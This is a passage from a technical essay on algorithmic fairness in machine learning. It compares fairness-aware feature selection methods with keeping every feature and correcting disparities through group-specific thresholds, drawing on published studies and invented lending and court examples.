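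The same survey offers a partial reply. Respondents rated each feature on eight properties, including relevance, privacy, whether a person can change it, and whether it causes the outcome. Using only these ratings, a single simple classifier correctly predicted whether someone would call the feature fair 88% of the time for the workers and 87% for the other sample. People therefore seem to reason alike about fairness but disagree about the facts, and evidence can change beliefs about facts. Nyarko and colleagues' experiment on blind risk tools also supports this conclusion.

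Respondents agreed least about whether membership of a protected group causes a feature, and whether using the feature causes disparities. Even researchers often cannot settle these questions with data alone. Some respondents may also have disliked a feature first and called it irrelevant afterwards. A separate pilot that never mentioned fairness produced similar ratings overall, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out for individuals.

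A more troubling result for anyone who wants a remedy for discrimination is that the two properties concerning discrimination did not help predict people's judgements once the other properties were taken into account. Relevance mattered most, with each extra point on a seven-point scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47. High process fairness therefore mostly shows that people find the features relevant, and they may accept a relevant feature that widens the gap between groups. In the 2016 survey, 83% of respondents would have kept prior offences even if doing so raised Black defendants' risk ratings.

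The ratings also depend on who answers. That survey included three Black respondents. In the larger one, very conservative people rated features as fairer than very liberal people did, and were less bothered by disparity. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not claim that Mechanical Turk workers are the right judges, and suggest that a developer could ask domain experts or any other group. This makes the method flexible, but whoever picks the panel can influence which features are chosen.

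Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that the score ignores how the classifier uses its inputs. Two classifiers with the same features get the same process fairness score even if one relies almost entirely on the least popular feature. They prefer to compare explanations of the classifier's decisions for similar people in different groups, much as the Equal Treatment Inspector does. A developer could use the survey to choose the inputs and the explanations to check the trained classifier.

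### Penalising unfairness during selection

Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that improves the classifier most. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, changed what counts as an improvement. At each step their method maximises

accuracy − w × unfairness

where the developer chooses the weight w. They measured accuracy by AUC.

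The following numbers are invented. A lender's classifier already uses past defaults, and the lender is considering one more feature. Here, unfairness means the equal opportunity gap.

| Features | AUC | Gap | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past defaults only | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.65 | **0.50** |
| Add postcode | 0.78 | 0.20 | **0.78** | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
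| Add income | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.76 | **0.71** | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Add time in current job | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.70 | **0.67** | 0.49 |

With no penalty, the lender adds the postcode. At a penalty weight of 0.5 it adds income, and at 1 it adds time in the current job. At 4 every candidate lowers the score, so the lender stops adding features. A weight of 1 means the lender will give up one point of AUC to remove one point of gap, and the lender cannot tell from the data whether that is a reasonable trade.

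Belitz and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 4 on four datasets, one of them simulated, with six measures of unfairness and three kinds of classifier. For most combinations, unfairness and accuracy both fell as the weight rose. The method also chose the sensitive attribute less often. In a few combinations, unfairness was low from the start, and changing the weight affected neither unfairness nor accuracy. Belitz and colleagues take this as evidence that the method doesn't reduce accuracy without also reducing unfairness. That is a reasonable reading, although a penalty on unfairness that was already close to zero could hardly have had much effect.

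### Scores that do not need a classifier

The result of forward selection depends on the classifier and on the order in which features enter. Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, calculate scores from the data alone, using mutual information. I(X; Y) is how much X reveals about Y. For a set of features X,

accuracy(X) = I(Y; X | S, all other features)

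discrimination(X) = SI(Y; X, S) × I(X; S) × I(X; S | Y)

The first formula gives the information about the label that would be lost if the developer dropped X. In the second, SI is the information about the label that X and the sensitive attribute S both carry. The other two factors measure how well X predicts S, first among everyone and then among people with the same label. The three factors are multiplied, so a feature scores zero if it is unrelated to the label, to S, or to S among people with the same label.

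These scores apply to sets of features, so Khodadadian and colleagues use Shapley values to score a single feature. They add the features one at a time, note how much the set's score rises when the feature enters, and average that rise over every possible order. The final score is the feature's share of accuracy minus α times its share of discrimination.

On COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute and 5,334 defendants, the shares were as follows.

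| Feature | Accuracy (hundredths) | Discrimination (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 3.61 | 5.05 |
| Length of stay in jail | 1.83 | 2.31 |
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 |
| Gender | 0.42 | 1.68 |
| Degree of the charge | 0.17 | 1.39 |

If a developer drops every feature with a negative final score, all five stay when α is 1,000. At 3,000 only prior offences and length of stay remain, and at 7,500 only length of stay does. Nothing in the method favours any of these values, so the developer faces much the same choice as in setting the weight w.

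The two approaches also give very different results for prior offences. The public rated them the fairest feature in COMPAS, but Khodadadian and colleagues found them the second most discriminatory, after age. When they trained classifiers with one feature left out, removing age or prior offences reduced the difference between the groups' predictions the most. Both findings can be true, because a feature can be relevant to reoffending and still account for much of the racial gap in predictions.

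The formula has two weaknesses that its creators say little about. A feature that copied a biased label exactly would score zero for discrimination, because it would add no information about S among people with the same label. And if ten columns all record the same proxy, the formula gives each a tenth of the discrimination score, so each may look harmless.

### Building new features and searching many subsets

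Feature selection can only keep or drop existing columns. *Automated Feature Engineering for Algorithmic Fairness* (Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan, 2021) presents FairExp, a system that builds new features from the existing ones, then selects for both accuracy and fairness. Suppose members of group A typically borrow 20,000 on an income of 40,000, and members of group B typically borrow 10,000 on an income of 20,000. The loan and the income each reveal the group, but their ratio is 0.5 for both groups and may predict repayment better than either amount. Salazar and colleagues report that on three well-known datasets, FairExp was more accurate than other fairness-aware methods and about as fair or fairer.

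Feature construction can create proxies as well as remove them, for instance by combining the two account flags that SeqSel got wrong, so whether it helps depends on the selection step. That step also has many candidates to screen, since taking the sums, differences, products and both quotients of all pairs of 20 columns makes 950 new features.

Many-objective feature selection searches such spaces without fixing a weight in advance. The version in *A data-science pipeline to enable the Interpretability of Many-Objective Feature Selection* (2023) has up to six objectives: a small subset, little redundancy, two measures of predictive performance, demographic parity and equalized odds. An evolutionary algorithm starts from subsets of one feature each and repeatedly produces new subsets from the better ones. It looks for subsets that no other subset beats on one objective without doing worse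 on another, and presents these to the user as options.

Njoku, Abelló and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on 15 datasets against three baselines, including IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit. They found significantly higher accuracy and better demographic parity and equalized odds. This is broader evidence than most fair selection methods have. But the two fairness measures conflict when base rates differ, so somebody still has to choose among the options the search produces. Brookhouse and Freitas (2023), in *Fair Feature Selection*, compare this kind of search with one that ranks the objectives by priority. Ranking at least requires the developer to state the priorities beforehand.

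Searching for fairness alone can produce a classifier that predicts poorly. *Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2022) lists the fairest subsets its algorithms found and their F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. On German Credit, some of these subsets had no disparity and an F1 score of 0.82. A classifier that approved everybody would get the same score, because 70% of the borrowers have a good label. On another dataset, the F1 score fell as low as 0.0004 because the classifier found almost none of the positive cases.

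### What a fairness importance score measures

Some recent tools score features without choosing among them. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, define the score of a feature as

gap without the feature − gap with it

A negative score means removing the feature shrinks the gap. To calculate the first term, the developer removes the column or shuffles its values among people, then retrains the classifier. To save time, Little and colleagues train 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the people and a random fifth of the columns, and compare the models that lack a column with the average across all 2,000.

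On Adult, "husband" had the most negative score for the gap between men and women. Weekly hours also widened the gap but were important for accuracy. On German Credit, loan length and size predicted well without widening the gap between the sexes, though this result means little because the dataset doesn't properly record sex.

The score measures what happens after retraining, which can differ greatly from what the feature does in the current classifier. Suppose the lender with two postcodes also records a surname that reveals the group exactly. The approval gap is 60 points with both features, 100 with only the surname, 60 with only the postcode, and zero with neither. Removing the postcode widens the gap by 40 points, so the postcode seems to promote fairness. If the lender had never recorded surnames, removing the postcode would have closed the gap. The surname scores zero because removing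 it leaves the gap at 60.

Shapley values average over these cases and assign 50 of the 60 points to the surname and 10 to the postcode. But as long as the lender has the postcode, the surname doesn't affect any decision.

Correlated features can also mask each other's effect on the score. If the lender recorded a telephone area code that matched the postcode, removing either one would change nothing, and both would score zero. Little and colleagues acknowledge this problem for shuffling and suggest shuffling related features together, which works if the developer knows which ones are related. Even a reliable score does not show why a feature differs between groups, or therefore whether its influence is acceptable.

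#### The same feature under two measures

A study of 446,902 mortgage applications in New York State shows how much can depend on the measure. In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, Atif and Giudici (2026) trained four kinds of classifier, without using race, to predict which applications lenders had refused in 2017. They ranked applicants by the size of the prediction error and compared the curves of accumulated error for each racial group. A score of 1 means the two groups' curves match. They also calculated a test statistic, which is larger the further the curves are from what chance would produce given the groups' sizes.

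They then removed each feature in turn and retrained. These are the results for the random forest.

| Features | Fairness score | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 19.4 |
| Without the purpose of the loan | 0.75 | 40.9 |
| Without the minority population of the area | 0.66 | 12.5 |

Based on the fairness score, Atif and Giudici conclude that removing the loan's purpose considerably improves fairness, although a significant disparity remains. But removing it doubled the test statistic, which also rose for the other three classifiers. The area's minority population is one of the most obvious proxies for race a lender could have. Removing this feature slightly lowered the fairness score but reduced the test statistic by a third.

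The statistic is probably the better guide here. Only 9% of the applicants belonged to the minority group, and Atif and Giudici's own simulation shows that the score can move in the wrong direction in such cases. When they made predictions for a 10% minority less reliable, the fairness score rose for all four classifiers, while the test correctly detected the change. They present the removal results only as associations. They also cite work by Hurlin and colleagues, who found that retraining without a suspect feature does not always restore fairness, partly because correlated features take its place, and that suppressing the feature's influence sometimes works better.

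A defender of scoring can reply that any sensible audit would use several measures and datasets. Such an audit would have exposed the problem in the mortgage data, but when the measures disagree, the developer still needs a reason to trust one of them.

### Overfitting the fairness measure

A program that tries many subsets of features will find some that look fair by luck. Suppose a lender tests classifiers on 100 people from each group, and every classifier's true approval rates are 60% for one group and 50% for the other. Chance moves the measured gap by about 7 points either way. If the lender compares 50 subsets and their errors are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one shows no gap at all. Real subsets share features, so their errors are correlated and that chance is lower, but a search may also try thousands of subsets.

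The risk is greatest with little data. In *Evaluating Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Zawad and Washington (2024) chose features for three medical tasks by a score that weighted accuracy equally with the ratio of the two sexes' positive prediction rates. One task was to detect Parkinson's disease from the typing of 83 people. The ratio moved from 1.18 to 0.98, where 1 is ideal, but the variation between samples was 0.40 before and 0.21 after, so the improvement could easily be noise. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy in each label class, fell from 83% to 76%.

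The result for coronary artery disease, with 6,611 records, is more convincing. The demographic parity gap fell from 15 to 11 points and balanced accuracy rose slightly, and both changes were larger than the variation between samples. But Zawad and Washington don't describe a separate test set for any of the tasks, so they may have selected and tested the features on the same data, which would make the results look better than they are.

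The standard precaution is to set some data aside until the search is over, then measure the gap on that data only once. This works well for a bank with half a million applications. With 83 people, a third of the data is only about 28 people. Even if they were evenly split between the sexes, chance would typically move the gap by about 19 points.

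## The case for keeping every feature and correcting the disparity elsewhere

Suppose 100 defendants have identical criminal records. Eighty are men, of whom 48 will reoffend if a court releases them, and 20 are women, of whom 8 will. The court detains anyone whose estimated chance of reoffending is above 50%. A rule that ignores sex estimates a 56% chance for everyone, so the court detains all 100. Adding sex to the rule changes the estimates to 60% for the men and 40% for the women, so the court releases the women.

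The blind rule has no demographic parity gap, but it detains 12 women who would not have reoffended, because most people with their record are men. If there were 40 men and 60 women, and each sex reoffended at the same rate as before, the blind estimate would be 48% and the court would release everyone, so the blind rule would benefit the men. Some authorities already assess the sexes separately. Oregon's rules on registered sex offenders, quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), require agencies to score adult men with an actuarial tool called Static-99R. The rules list separate risk factors for women.

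People who start from cases like this would give the classifier every feature, including the sensitive attribute, and correct any disparity when turning its predictions into decisions. *Race-Aware Algorithms* describes a consensus that hiding race or sex from a model will not by itself prevent discriminatory effects, and adds that discarding the information makes bias harder to detect. People agree much less on what the correction should be.

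### Simple rules and disadvantaged applicants

The example with the defendants works because sex predicts reoffending even among people with the same record. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, made a case for complex rules that holds even when the sensitive attribute has no predictive value of its own. They assume that each applicant has a merit f(x), which depends on the applicant's features x but not on group. They also assume that a disadvantaged group D has fewer of the good profiles than an advantaged group A, in the following sense:

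if f(x) > f(x′), then μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

Here μ(x, A) is the share of the population that belongs to A and has profile x. The better the profile, the more A outnumbers D among the people who have it.

A decision-maker scores the applicants and admits a fixed share of them, starting from the top. Efficiency is the average merit of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who belong to D. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing the values of some features and leaving the rest open, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average merit. Dropping a feature produces a rule of this kind, and so does a short decision tree. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved two theorems:

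1. Every simple rule that lumps together people of different merit can be improved. Some other rule does at least as well on both efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some admission rate.
2. If such a rule ignores group membership, adding group membership makes it more efficient and less equitable.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the first theorem by finding people whom the rule has put in the wrong cell. If a cell contains both the A and the D applicants for every profile in it, the members of D with the best profile have more merit than the cell's average. Moving some of them into their own cell, ahead of the others, raises both measures, because they are better than average and all from D. In other cells, moving the weakest members of A back has the same effect. The difficult case is a rule whose mixed cells each contain only one group. They show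 that such a rule must rank some member of A above a member of D with the same profile, and that correcting this improves both measures. The improved rule sometimes has to move only some of a set of identical applicants, which in practice means drawing lots.

The second theorem follows more directly from the assumption about profiles. Within any cell, members of A tend to have better profiles than members of D, so their average merit is higher. Splitting the cell by group therefore ranks A above D. For example, a college that drops admissions essays gains a reason to mark down applicants from poor schools, because fewer of them would have written strong essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see the same mechanism in "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records.

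#### The theorems applied to the lender

The lender with two groups and two postcodes meets the assumptions, with repayment as merit and group B as the disadvantaged group. Suppose it has enough money to lend to only 100 of its 200 applicants.

| How the lender chooses | Loans repaid | Loans to group B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 50% |
| Group A first | 72% | 0% |
| Northerners in group B first, then at random | 62% | 56% |
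| Northerners first | 80% | 20% |

Choosing at random is the simplest possible rule, with a single cell. Using group membership raises repayment from 60% to 72% and excludes group B, as the second theorem implies. The third row shows the improvement that the first theorem guarantees. Twenty members of group B live in the north, and choosing them first raises both repayment and group B's share.

But a lender that gets the postcode back and cares about repayment will rank everyone by it, which lowers group B's share from 50% to 20% instead of producing the result in the third row. The theorem establishes that a better rule exists, but not that restoring a dropped feature raises equity. In this case the better rule requires group membership as well as the postcode, and a lender willing to use both for group B's benefit.

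Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge this in an example where applicants need two qualifications. Suppose members of A have the first with a probability of 0.9 and the second with a probability of 0.8, while for members of D the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. At an admission rate of 37%, a college that looks only at the first qualification draws 10% of its students from D. A college that looks at both admits only people who have both, and less than 3% of them are from D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that this doesn't make simpler rules fairer, because a third rule beats the simple one on both efficiency and equity. That is true, but a developer who expects the college to use the full ranking has a good reason to prefer the simple rule.

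The theorem also gives no way of comparing two sets of features. No dataset records everything that affects repayment, so a classifier with 50 features is a simplification too, and the theorem implies that someone could improve it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that 50 features are better for the disadvantaged group than 10.

In one of their constructions, an applicant is qualified if he or she has at least two of three skills. Members of group A have each skill with a probability of 0.9, and members of group D have each with a probability of 0.1. The groups are equally large, and the employer will hire half the applicants. If the employer can look at only one skill, 91% of the people it hires are qualified. If it can look only at group membership, 97% are. A feature selection program limited to one feature would therefore choose the sensitive attribute, although group has no effect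 on whether someone is qualified once the skills are known.

The assumption about profiles is demanding because A's advantage has to grow at every step up in merit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a higher average for A is not enough. In their counterexample, the average merit is 0.182 in A and 0.174 in D, but D has more of the very best applicants. When the decision-maker sees only one of the two features, members of D are better than members of A with the same value of that feature, and adding group membership raises both efficiency and equity. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses when members who share a characteristic are compared. It is not known how far the assumption can be weakened, so for now a developer would have to check it in the data, which requires knowing each applicant's true merit.

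### Separating the prediction from the decision

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness should change how a decision-maker uses predictions, not the predictions themselves. For example, a college that wants to admit 100 white and 20 Black students does best to take the 100 strongest white applicants and the 20 strongest Black ones, and it needs the most accurate predictions available to find them. A stronger preference for diversity would change how many students it admits from each group, but would not give it a reason to want worse predictions. A later theoretical paper by Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan reaches the same conclusion.

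The evidence came from an American survey that followed a national sample of people who were in eighth grade in 1988. Kleinberg and colleagues used the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had gone on to a four-year college, and trained models to predict who would have a grade average below 2.75. They then simulated admissions, ranking the two groups separately and varying how far down each list the college went. With the share of low-grade students held at 14%, the share of Black students depended heavily on the model:

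- 7% with a model that ignored race
- 11% with a model that ignored race, after an adjustment that gave Black and white students the same average on every predictor
- 19% with a model that used race

The blind model did badly because the links between high-school results and college grades differed by race. It had to treat a given test score the same way for everyone, so it ranked the Black applicants in the wrong order. It placed some students in the second-riskiest tenth whom the model that used race placed in the safest tenth.

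Suppose managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest mark. A model that predicts employees' sales without sex as a feature will give the ratings some weight, since they are informative about the men, and will underestimate the women's sales. If sex is included, the model can use the ratings for men and ignore them for women.

The size of the effect in the college data is less certain than its direction. The data include only 469 Black students, so each tenth of their distribution contains about 47. The simulated college also chose among people whom real colleges had already admitted, and their grades came from many institutions with different standards. A single college using its own records might find a much smaller difference.

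The principle also depends on accurate labels. In the earlier example of label bias, the records listed 40% of group B's repaid loans as defaults. Keeping group membership as a feature helps here, because random errors of this kind then multiply every estimate for group B by 0.6 and leave the order of its members unchanged. A lender that knew the error rate could lower group B's threshold from 50% to 30% and make the same decisions that accurate labels would have produced. But the lender can't get the error rate from the data, and if it kept every feature without adjusting the threshold, it would refuse creditworthy members of group B.

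### Group thresholds and fairness constraints

The simplest correction is to keep the most accurate score and apply a different threshold to each group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, showed why it is also the most accurate way of narrowing the demographic parity gap. Let p be a person's chance of a positive label, given all the features and S, and let d be 1 if the decision is favourable and 0 if not. Then

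accuracy = 1 − base rate + 2 × average of d(p − ½)

Only the last term depends on the decisions. For a fixed number of approvals in each group, that term is largest when the decision-maker approves the people with the highest p in each group, which means using one threshold per group. Any rule that has the same approval rates but makes different decisions is less accurate. Lipton and colleagues prove the result for full parity, for a gap below a chosen limit, and for ratio rules such as the 80% test, but they do not extend it to equal opportunity.

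The lender with 100 loans can use this rule to give each group 50. In group A it picks 50 of the 80 northerners. In group B it picks all 20 northerners and 30 southerners at random. The borrowers repay 68 loans. If the lender may use the postcode but not the group, it can approve the two groups equally only by treating northerners and southerners alike, and then borrowers repay only 60 loans. Parity reduces the number of repaid loans by 12 if the lender uses group membership and by 20 if it doesn't.

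Fairness constraints work during training. The program searches for the classifier that

minimises prediction error, subject to |approval rate in a − approval rate in b| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap that the developer will accept. Another version adds the gap to the error as a penalty, much as the selection method of Belitz and colleagues does when choosing features. Approval rates jump whenever a person crosses the threshold, which makes them awkward to optimise, so many methods constrain something smoother, such as the correlation between S and the score.

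A developer can combine a constraint with a classifier that uses S, but many methods, which Lipton and colleagues call disparate learning processes, use S only in training. These methods are appealing because they seem to achieve parity and blindness at once. But if the other features reveal S completely, a powerful enough method can reconstruct it and behave exactly as if S were an input. If they reveal S only partly, the method favors people who resemble the disadvantaged group.

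#### Hair length and computer science admissions

Lipton and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data on 2,000 job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, and men averaged 11 years of it while women averaged 5. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to the job, and women tended to have longer hair. A constrained classifier from Zafar and colleagues nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience whom the old process would have hired. It also hired some long-haired men in place of better-qualified people.

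The effect is weaker but still present in more realistic data. The second test used data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science, with an artificial bias that turned a quarter of the women's admissions into rejections. The other features predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. The constraint changed the decision for 43 students from admission to rejection, and 5 of them were women whose records resembled those of men.

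Without any correction, the women's predicted admission rate was 71.4% of the men's. The constrained classifier raised this to at most 77.6%. Group thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, which is only slightly higher. More importantly, thresholds could bring the ratio to about 100% while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table gives the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates, where 100% means parity. It compares the thresholds at the same accuracy as the constrained classifier.

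| Dataset and attribute | Ratio, no correction | Ratio, constraint without S | Ratio, group thresholds | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, gender | 31% | 29% | 53% | 85% | 85% |
| Bank marketing, marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Credit card default, gender | 88% | 85% | 100% | 82% | 74% |
| Employee attrition, marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% | 87% | 86% |
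| Customer attrition, marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% | 80% | 79% |

Thresholds did far better on three or four of the five datasets, and both methods reached parity on the marketing data. Some of the difference comes from the constraint used, which relies on an approximation with no guarantee. The constrained method lost accuracy and made the ratio worse on the credit card data, so a better constrained method might do somewhat better against thresholds. The theorem implies that no such method could outperform the best thresholds if the scores are accurate, but a developer may not have enough cases from small groups to estimate p well. In three of the datasets, a positive prediction means default or attrition, so the ratio measures balance rather than access to something people want.

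Another disadvantage of constraints is that they alter the score. An ordinary score estimates the chance of the recorded label, even if the label is biased. It isn't clear what a constrained score estimates, so a lender can't use it to set an interest rate or to see what a different threshold would cost.

#### One threshold or two

Supporters of accurate prediction disagree about whether to adjust the thresholds. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues for a single threshold on the best available risk scores. A court using any other rule could switch to a single threshold and detain fewer people while protecting the public equally well. On this view, a group with more high-risk members will have different detention and false positive rates from other groups, and neither difference is evidence of unfairness.

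One threshold is enough for the defendants at the start of this section, because using sex as a feature corrects the women's scores. The lender's scores are already accurate, and one threshold leaves group B with 20 of the 100 loans. Keeping every feature does not narrow that gap, so only the second threshold can. The case for using it depends on a reason to want more equal access to credit between the groups, not on accuracy.

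Equal access may also do harm that the gap doesn't measure. Of the 30 southerners in group B who receive loans under the parity rule, 18 default, and a default could leave them worse off than a refusal. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) objects in general to methods that minimise a measured disparity without accounting for its cause or the long-run effects of enforcing parity. A subsidy or a smaller loan might help those 30 people more than a lower threshold.

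### Is the full model usually fairer?

*Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that training on all the variables tends to be fairer in itself. The researchers, from the Italian bank UniCredit and two research institutions, advise developers to start with every potentially relevant variable, minimise the error, and only then assess fairness. The paper contains no experiment, so the recommendation depends on its mathematical argument.

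Let M be the model trained on all the variables and M′ the model trained on fewer. Danesi and colleagues note that M′ cannot have a lower error than M, since M is the best model. They then consider three cases, in which M is fairer than M′, the two are equally fair, or M′ is fairer. M is preferable in the first case and no worse in the second, so they conclude that it is "usually preferable or, at worst, equivalent (2 of 3 conditions)".

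Counting the three possibilities doesn't support the conclusion, because it doesn't show how often each occurs, and the third might occur nearly always. The same reasoning would also favour the smaller model, M′. It is fairer in the third case and as fair in the second, so it is preferable or equivalent in two cases out of three.

A lower error is also not a reliable sign of greater fairness, because removing a feature can improve one and worsen the other, or worsen both. Dropping both features closed the first lender's approval gap but raised the model's error, while leaving out race in the college data reduced both accuracy and access. The result depends on the data and the fairness measure, and a developer can find out only by training models with and without the features and comparing them.

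Danesi and colleagues have an answer for the third case. A developer who knows the sensitive attribute can identify people whom M′ treats fairly and M does not, and give those people the decision from M′. They show that

error after the changes ≤ error of M + (n / N) × largest squared error of M′ among those people

where n is the number of people who might be discriminated against and N the number of people in the data. For yes-or-no decisions the largest squared error is 1, so if the group makes up half the population, the bound lets the error rise by 50 percentage points. It guarantees very little.

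Changing the decisions one by one also may not reproduce the fairness of M′, because a gap between groups depends on the decisions made across both groups. For example, the lender approves only northerners when it has the postcode and everyone when it doesn't. If it applies the second model's decisions to the whole of group B, it approves all of group B and 80% of group A, which creates a 20-point gap in the other direction. To close the gap, it would have to approve only 60 of the 80 southerners in group B. Neither model determines which 60, so the method becomes a group threshold with random selection.

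The advice to keep every feature is sound in a more modest form, which is to train on every variable first and then decide whether to deploy a smaller model. Without the full model as a baseline, the developer can't tell how dropping a feature changed the model's performance or whom the change affected.

### Replies from defenders of blindness

Much of this case assumes that the decision-maker will use the sensitive attribute to help the disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem gives a reason to doubt this. Every lender has an incomplete set of features, so any lender may find that group membership improves its predictions at group B's expense, and it would have a commercial reason to use it. A ban on the attribute prevents the crudest form of this use and is easy to enforce. If lenders may use the attribute only for corrections, someone has to inspect how they trained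 their models and set their thresholds.

Rambachan and colleagues think inspection is the right remedy. In their model, the best regulation of a possibly prejudiced firm requires it to disclose its algorithm but doesn't restrict how it trains the algorithm. With that disclosure, algorithms discriminate less than human decision-makers would. This is a reasonable argument for replacing secretive human judgement with algorithms that regulators can examine, but it is weaker where regulators lack the staff or legal power to examine them. The protected attribute can also leak or be used for other purposes once a firm has collected it, and Danesi and colleagues acknowledge that European data protection law requires organisations to collect only the data they need.

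Using the attribute also means assigning everyone to a group. This is trivial in the lender example, which stipulates two groups, but real racial categories are contested and vary between countries and over time. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) discusses the mistake of treating race, a social construct, as skin type alone. When thresholds differ by group, applicants have a reason to dispute the lender's records or misreport their group. Under the parity rule, a southerner classified in group A has no chance of a loan, while one classified in group B has a 30 in 80 chance. The lender also needs a rule for people with parents from both groups. Defenders of group-aware methods can correctly reply that measuring a gap requires the same categories, but a classification error does more harm when it determines someone's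 threshold, because it can deny that person a loan rather than slightly distort an average in an audit.

Unequal treatment is probably the objection that matters most to the people affected. Under the parity rule, the lender refuses 30 northerners from group A who each have an 80% chance of repaying and lends to 30 southerners from group B who each have a 40% chance. In the opening example, 32 of the 80 men would not have reoffended, and the court detains them while releasing women with the same record. Each of those men could make the same complaint as the woman whose employer judged her by her group.

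Lipton and colleagues concede that some people will see group thresholds as a form of discrimination, and mention the dispute over Asian applicants to American universities, who are overrepresented among students and also face discrimination. They reply that a blind classifier with a parity constraint also treats individuals unequally, and does so less sensibly. Group thresholds keep the order within each group, so no woman loses a job to a less qualified woman, and the developer can set them so that no member of the disadvantaged group loses a favourable decision. The blind classifier gives no such protection to the woman with 12 years' experience and short hair. This argument answers people who want both blindness and parity, but not those who want blindness and would accept the gap.

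## How many features can be dropped before accuracy falls?

The accuracy lost by dropping a feature depends on how much of its information the remaining features also carry. Removal can therefore reduce accuracy, as people who would keep every feature expect, or make little difference, as people who would remove features expect.

### Redundant features

Many columns in a dataset measure nearly the same thing. Income, savings, house value and credit limit all partly reflect wealth. Suppose a lender has k features like these, each equal to an underlying quantity W plus its own random noise, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Together they explain this share of the variation in W:

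kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, one feature explains 50% of the variation, ten explain 91% and forty explain 98%, so the last thirty features add only 7 percentage points.

The information about the sensitive attribute S follows the same curve. Suppose W explains 30% of the variation in a numerical label, such as the amount repaid, and 20% of the variation in S, and that the features are related to the label and S only through W. Suppose also that the groups are equally large and that the features follow bell curves of the same width in each group.

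| Features kept | Variation in label explained | Variation in S explained | Proxy strength (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29% | 20% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 27% | 18% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 25% | 17% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 20% | 13% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 0.68 |

Because many of the features are redundant, the lender can drop 30 of the 40 and lose very little accuracy, but the remaining ten reveal group membership, S, almost as well as all 40 did. Each cut removes the same proportion of the information about S as of the information about the label, so dropping redundant features is a poor way to hide S. A first name is an exception because it reveals sex but otherwise does little to predict repayment.

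### The Markov boundary

The Markov boundary of the label is the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about it. If B is the boundary, then

P(Y | B) = P(Y | all features)

Under the usual assumptions about causal graphs, the Markov boundary is the set that FairCFS searches for under the name Markov blanket. Strictly, any larger set that contains the boundary is also a blanket. With unlimited data, a developer could drop every feature outside the boundary without losing accuracy.

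The Markov boundary depends on which features are available. If biased decisions make the sensitive attribute S affect the label directly, S belongs to the boundary, and a surname that predicts the label only by revealing S is redundant. If the developer withholds S, as unawareness requires, the surname becomes informative and enters the boundary.

With limited data, redundant columns can reduce accuracy. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, give the added error for ordinary linear regression with p features, n records and a noise variance of σ², provided that the p features include the whole boundary:

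added error = σ²p / (n − p − 1)

With 1,000 records, a model that uses 20 necessary features and 380 redundant ones has an error 67% above the unavoidable minimum. Dropping the redundant features reduces this excess to 2%. With only 20 redundant features, dropping them reduces the excess from 4% to 2%. Most fairness benchmarks are closer to the second case. Adult has 14 features and nearly 49,000 records, so removing redundant columns would improve accuracy little.

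#### Testing the boundary

Wan and colleagues tested the boundary on 3,450 simulated tasks, each with 1,000 records and between 40 and 1,000 features. They built the causal graphs themselves, so they knew the true boundary in every task. They trained six kinds of model to predict a numerical outcome, using either all the features or only those in the boundary.

| Model | Median reduction in error from using the true boundary |
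|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% |
| Neural network | 24% |
| TabICL | 18% |
| TabPFN | 12% |
| XGBoost | 4% |
| LASSO | 2% |

XGBoost, which builds decision trees, and the LASSO, a form of linear regression, gained least from feature selection because they already select features during training. Redundant columns reduced the accuracy even of TabICL and TabPFN, recent models trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables. All six models gained little when there were fewer than 200 features.

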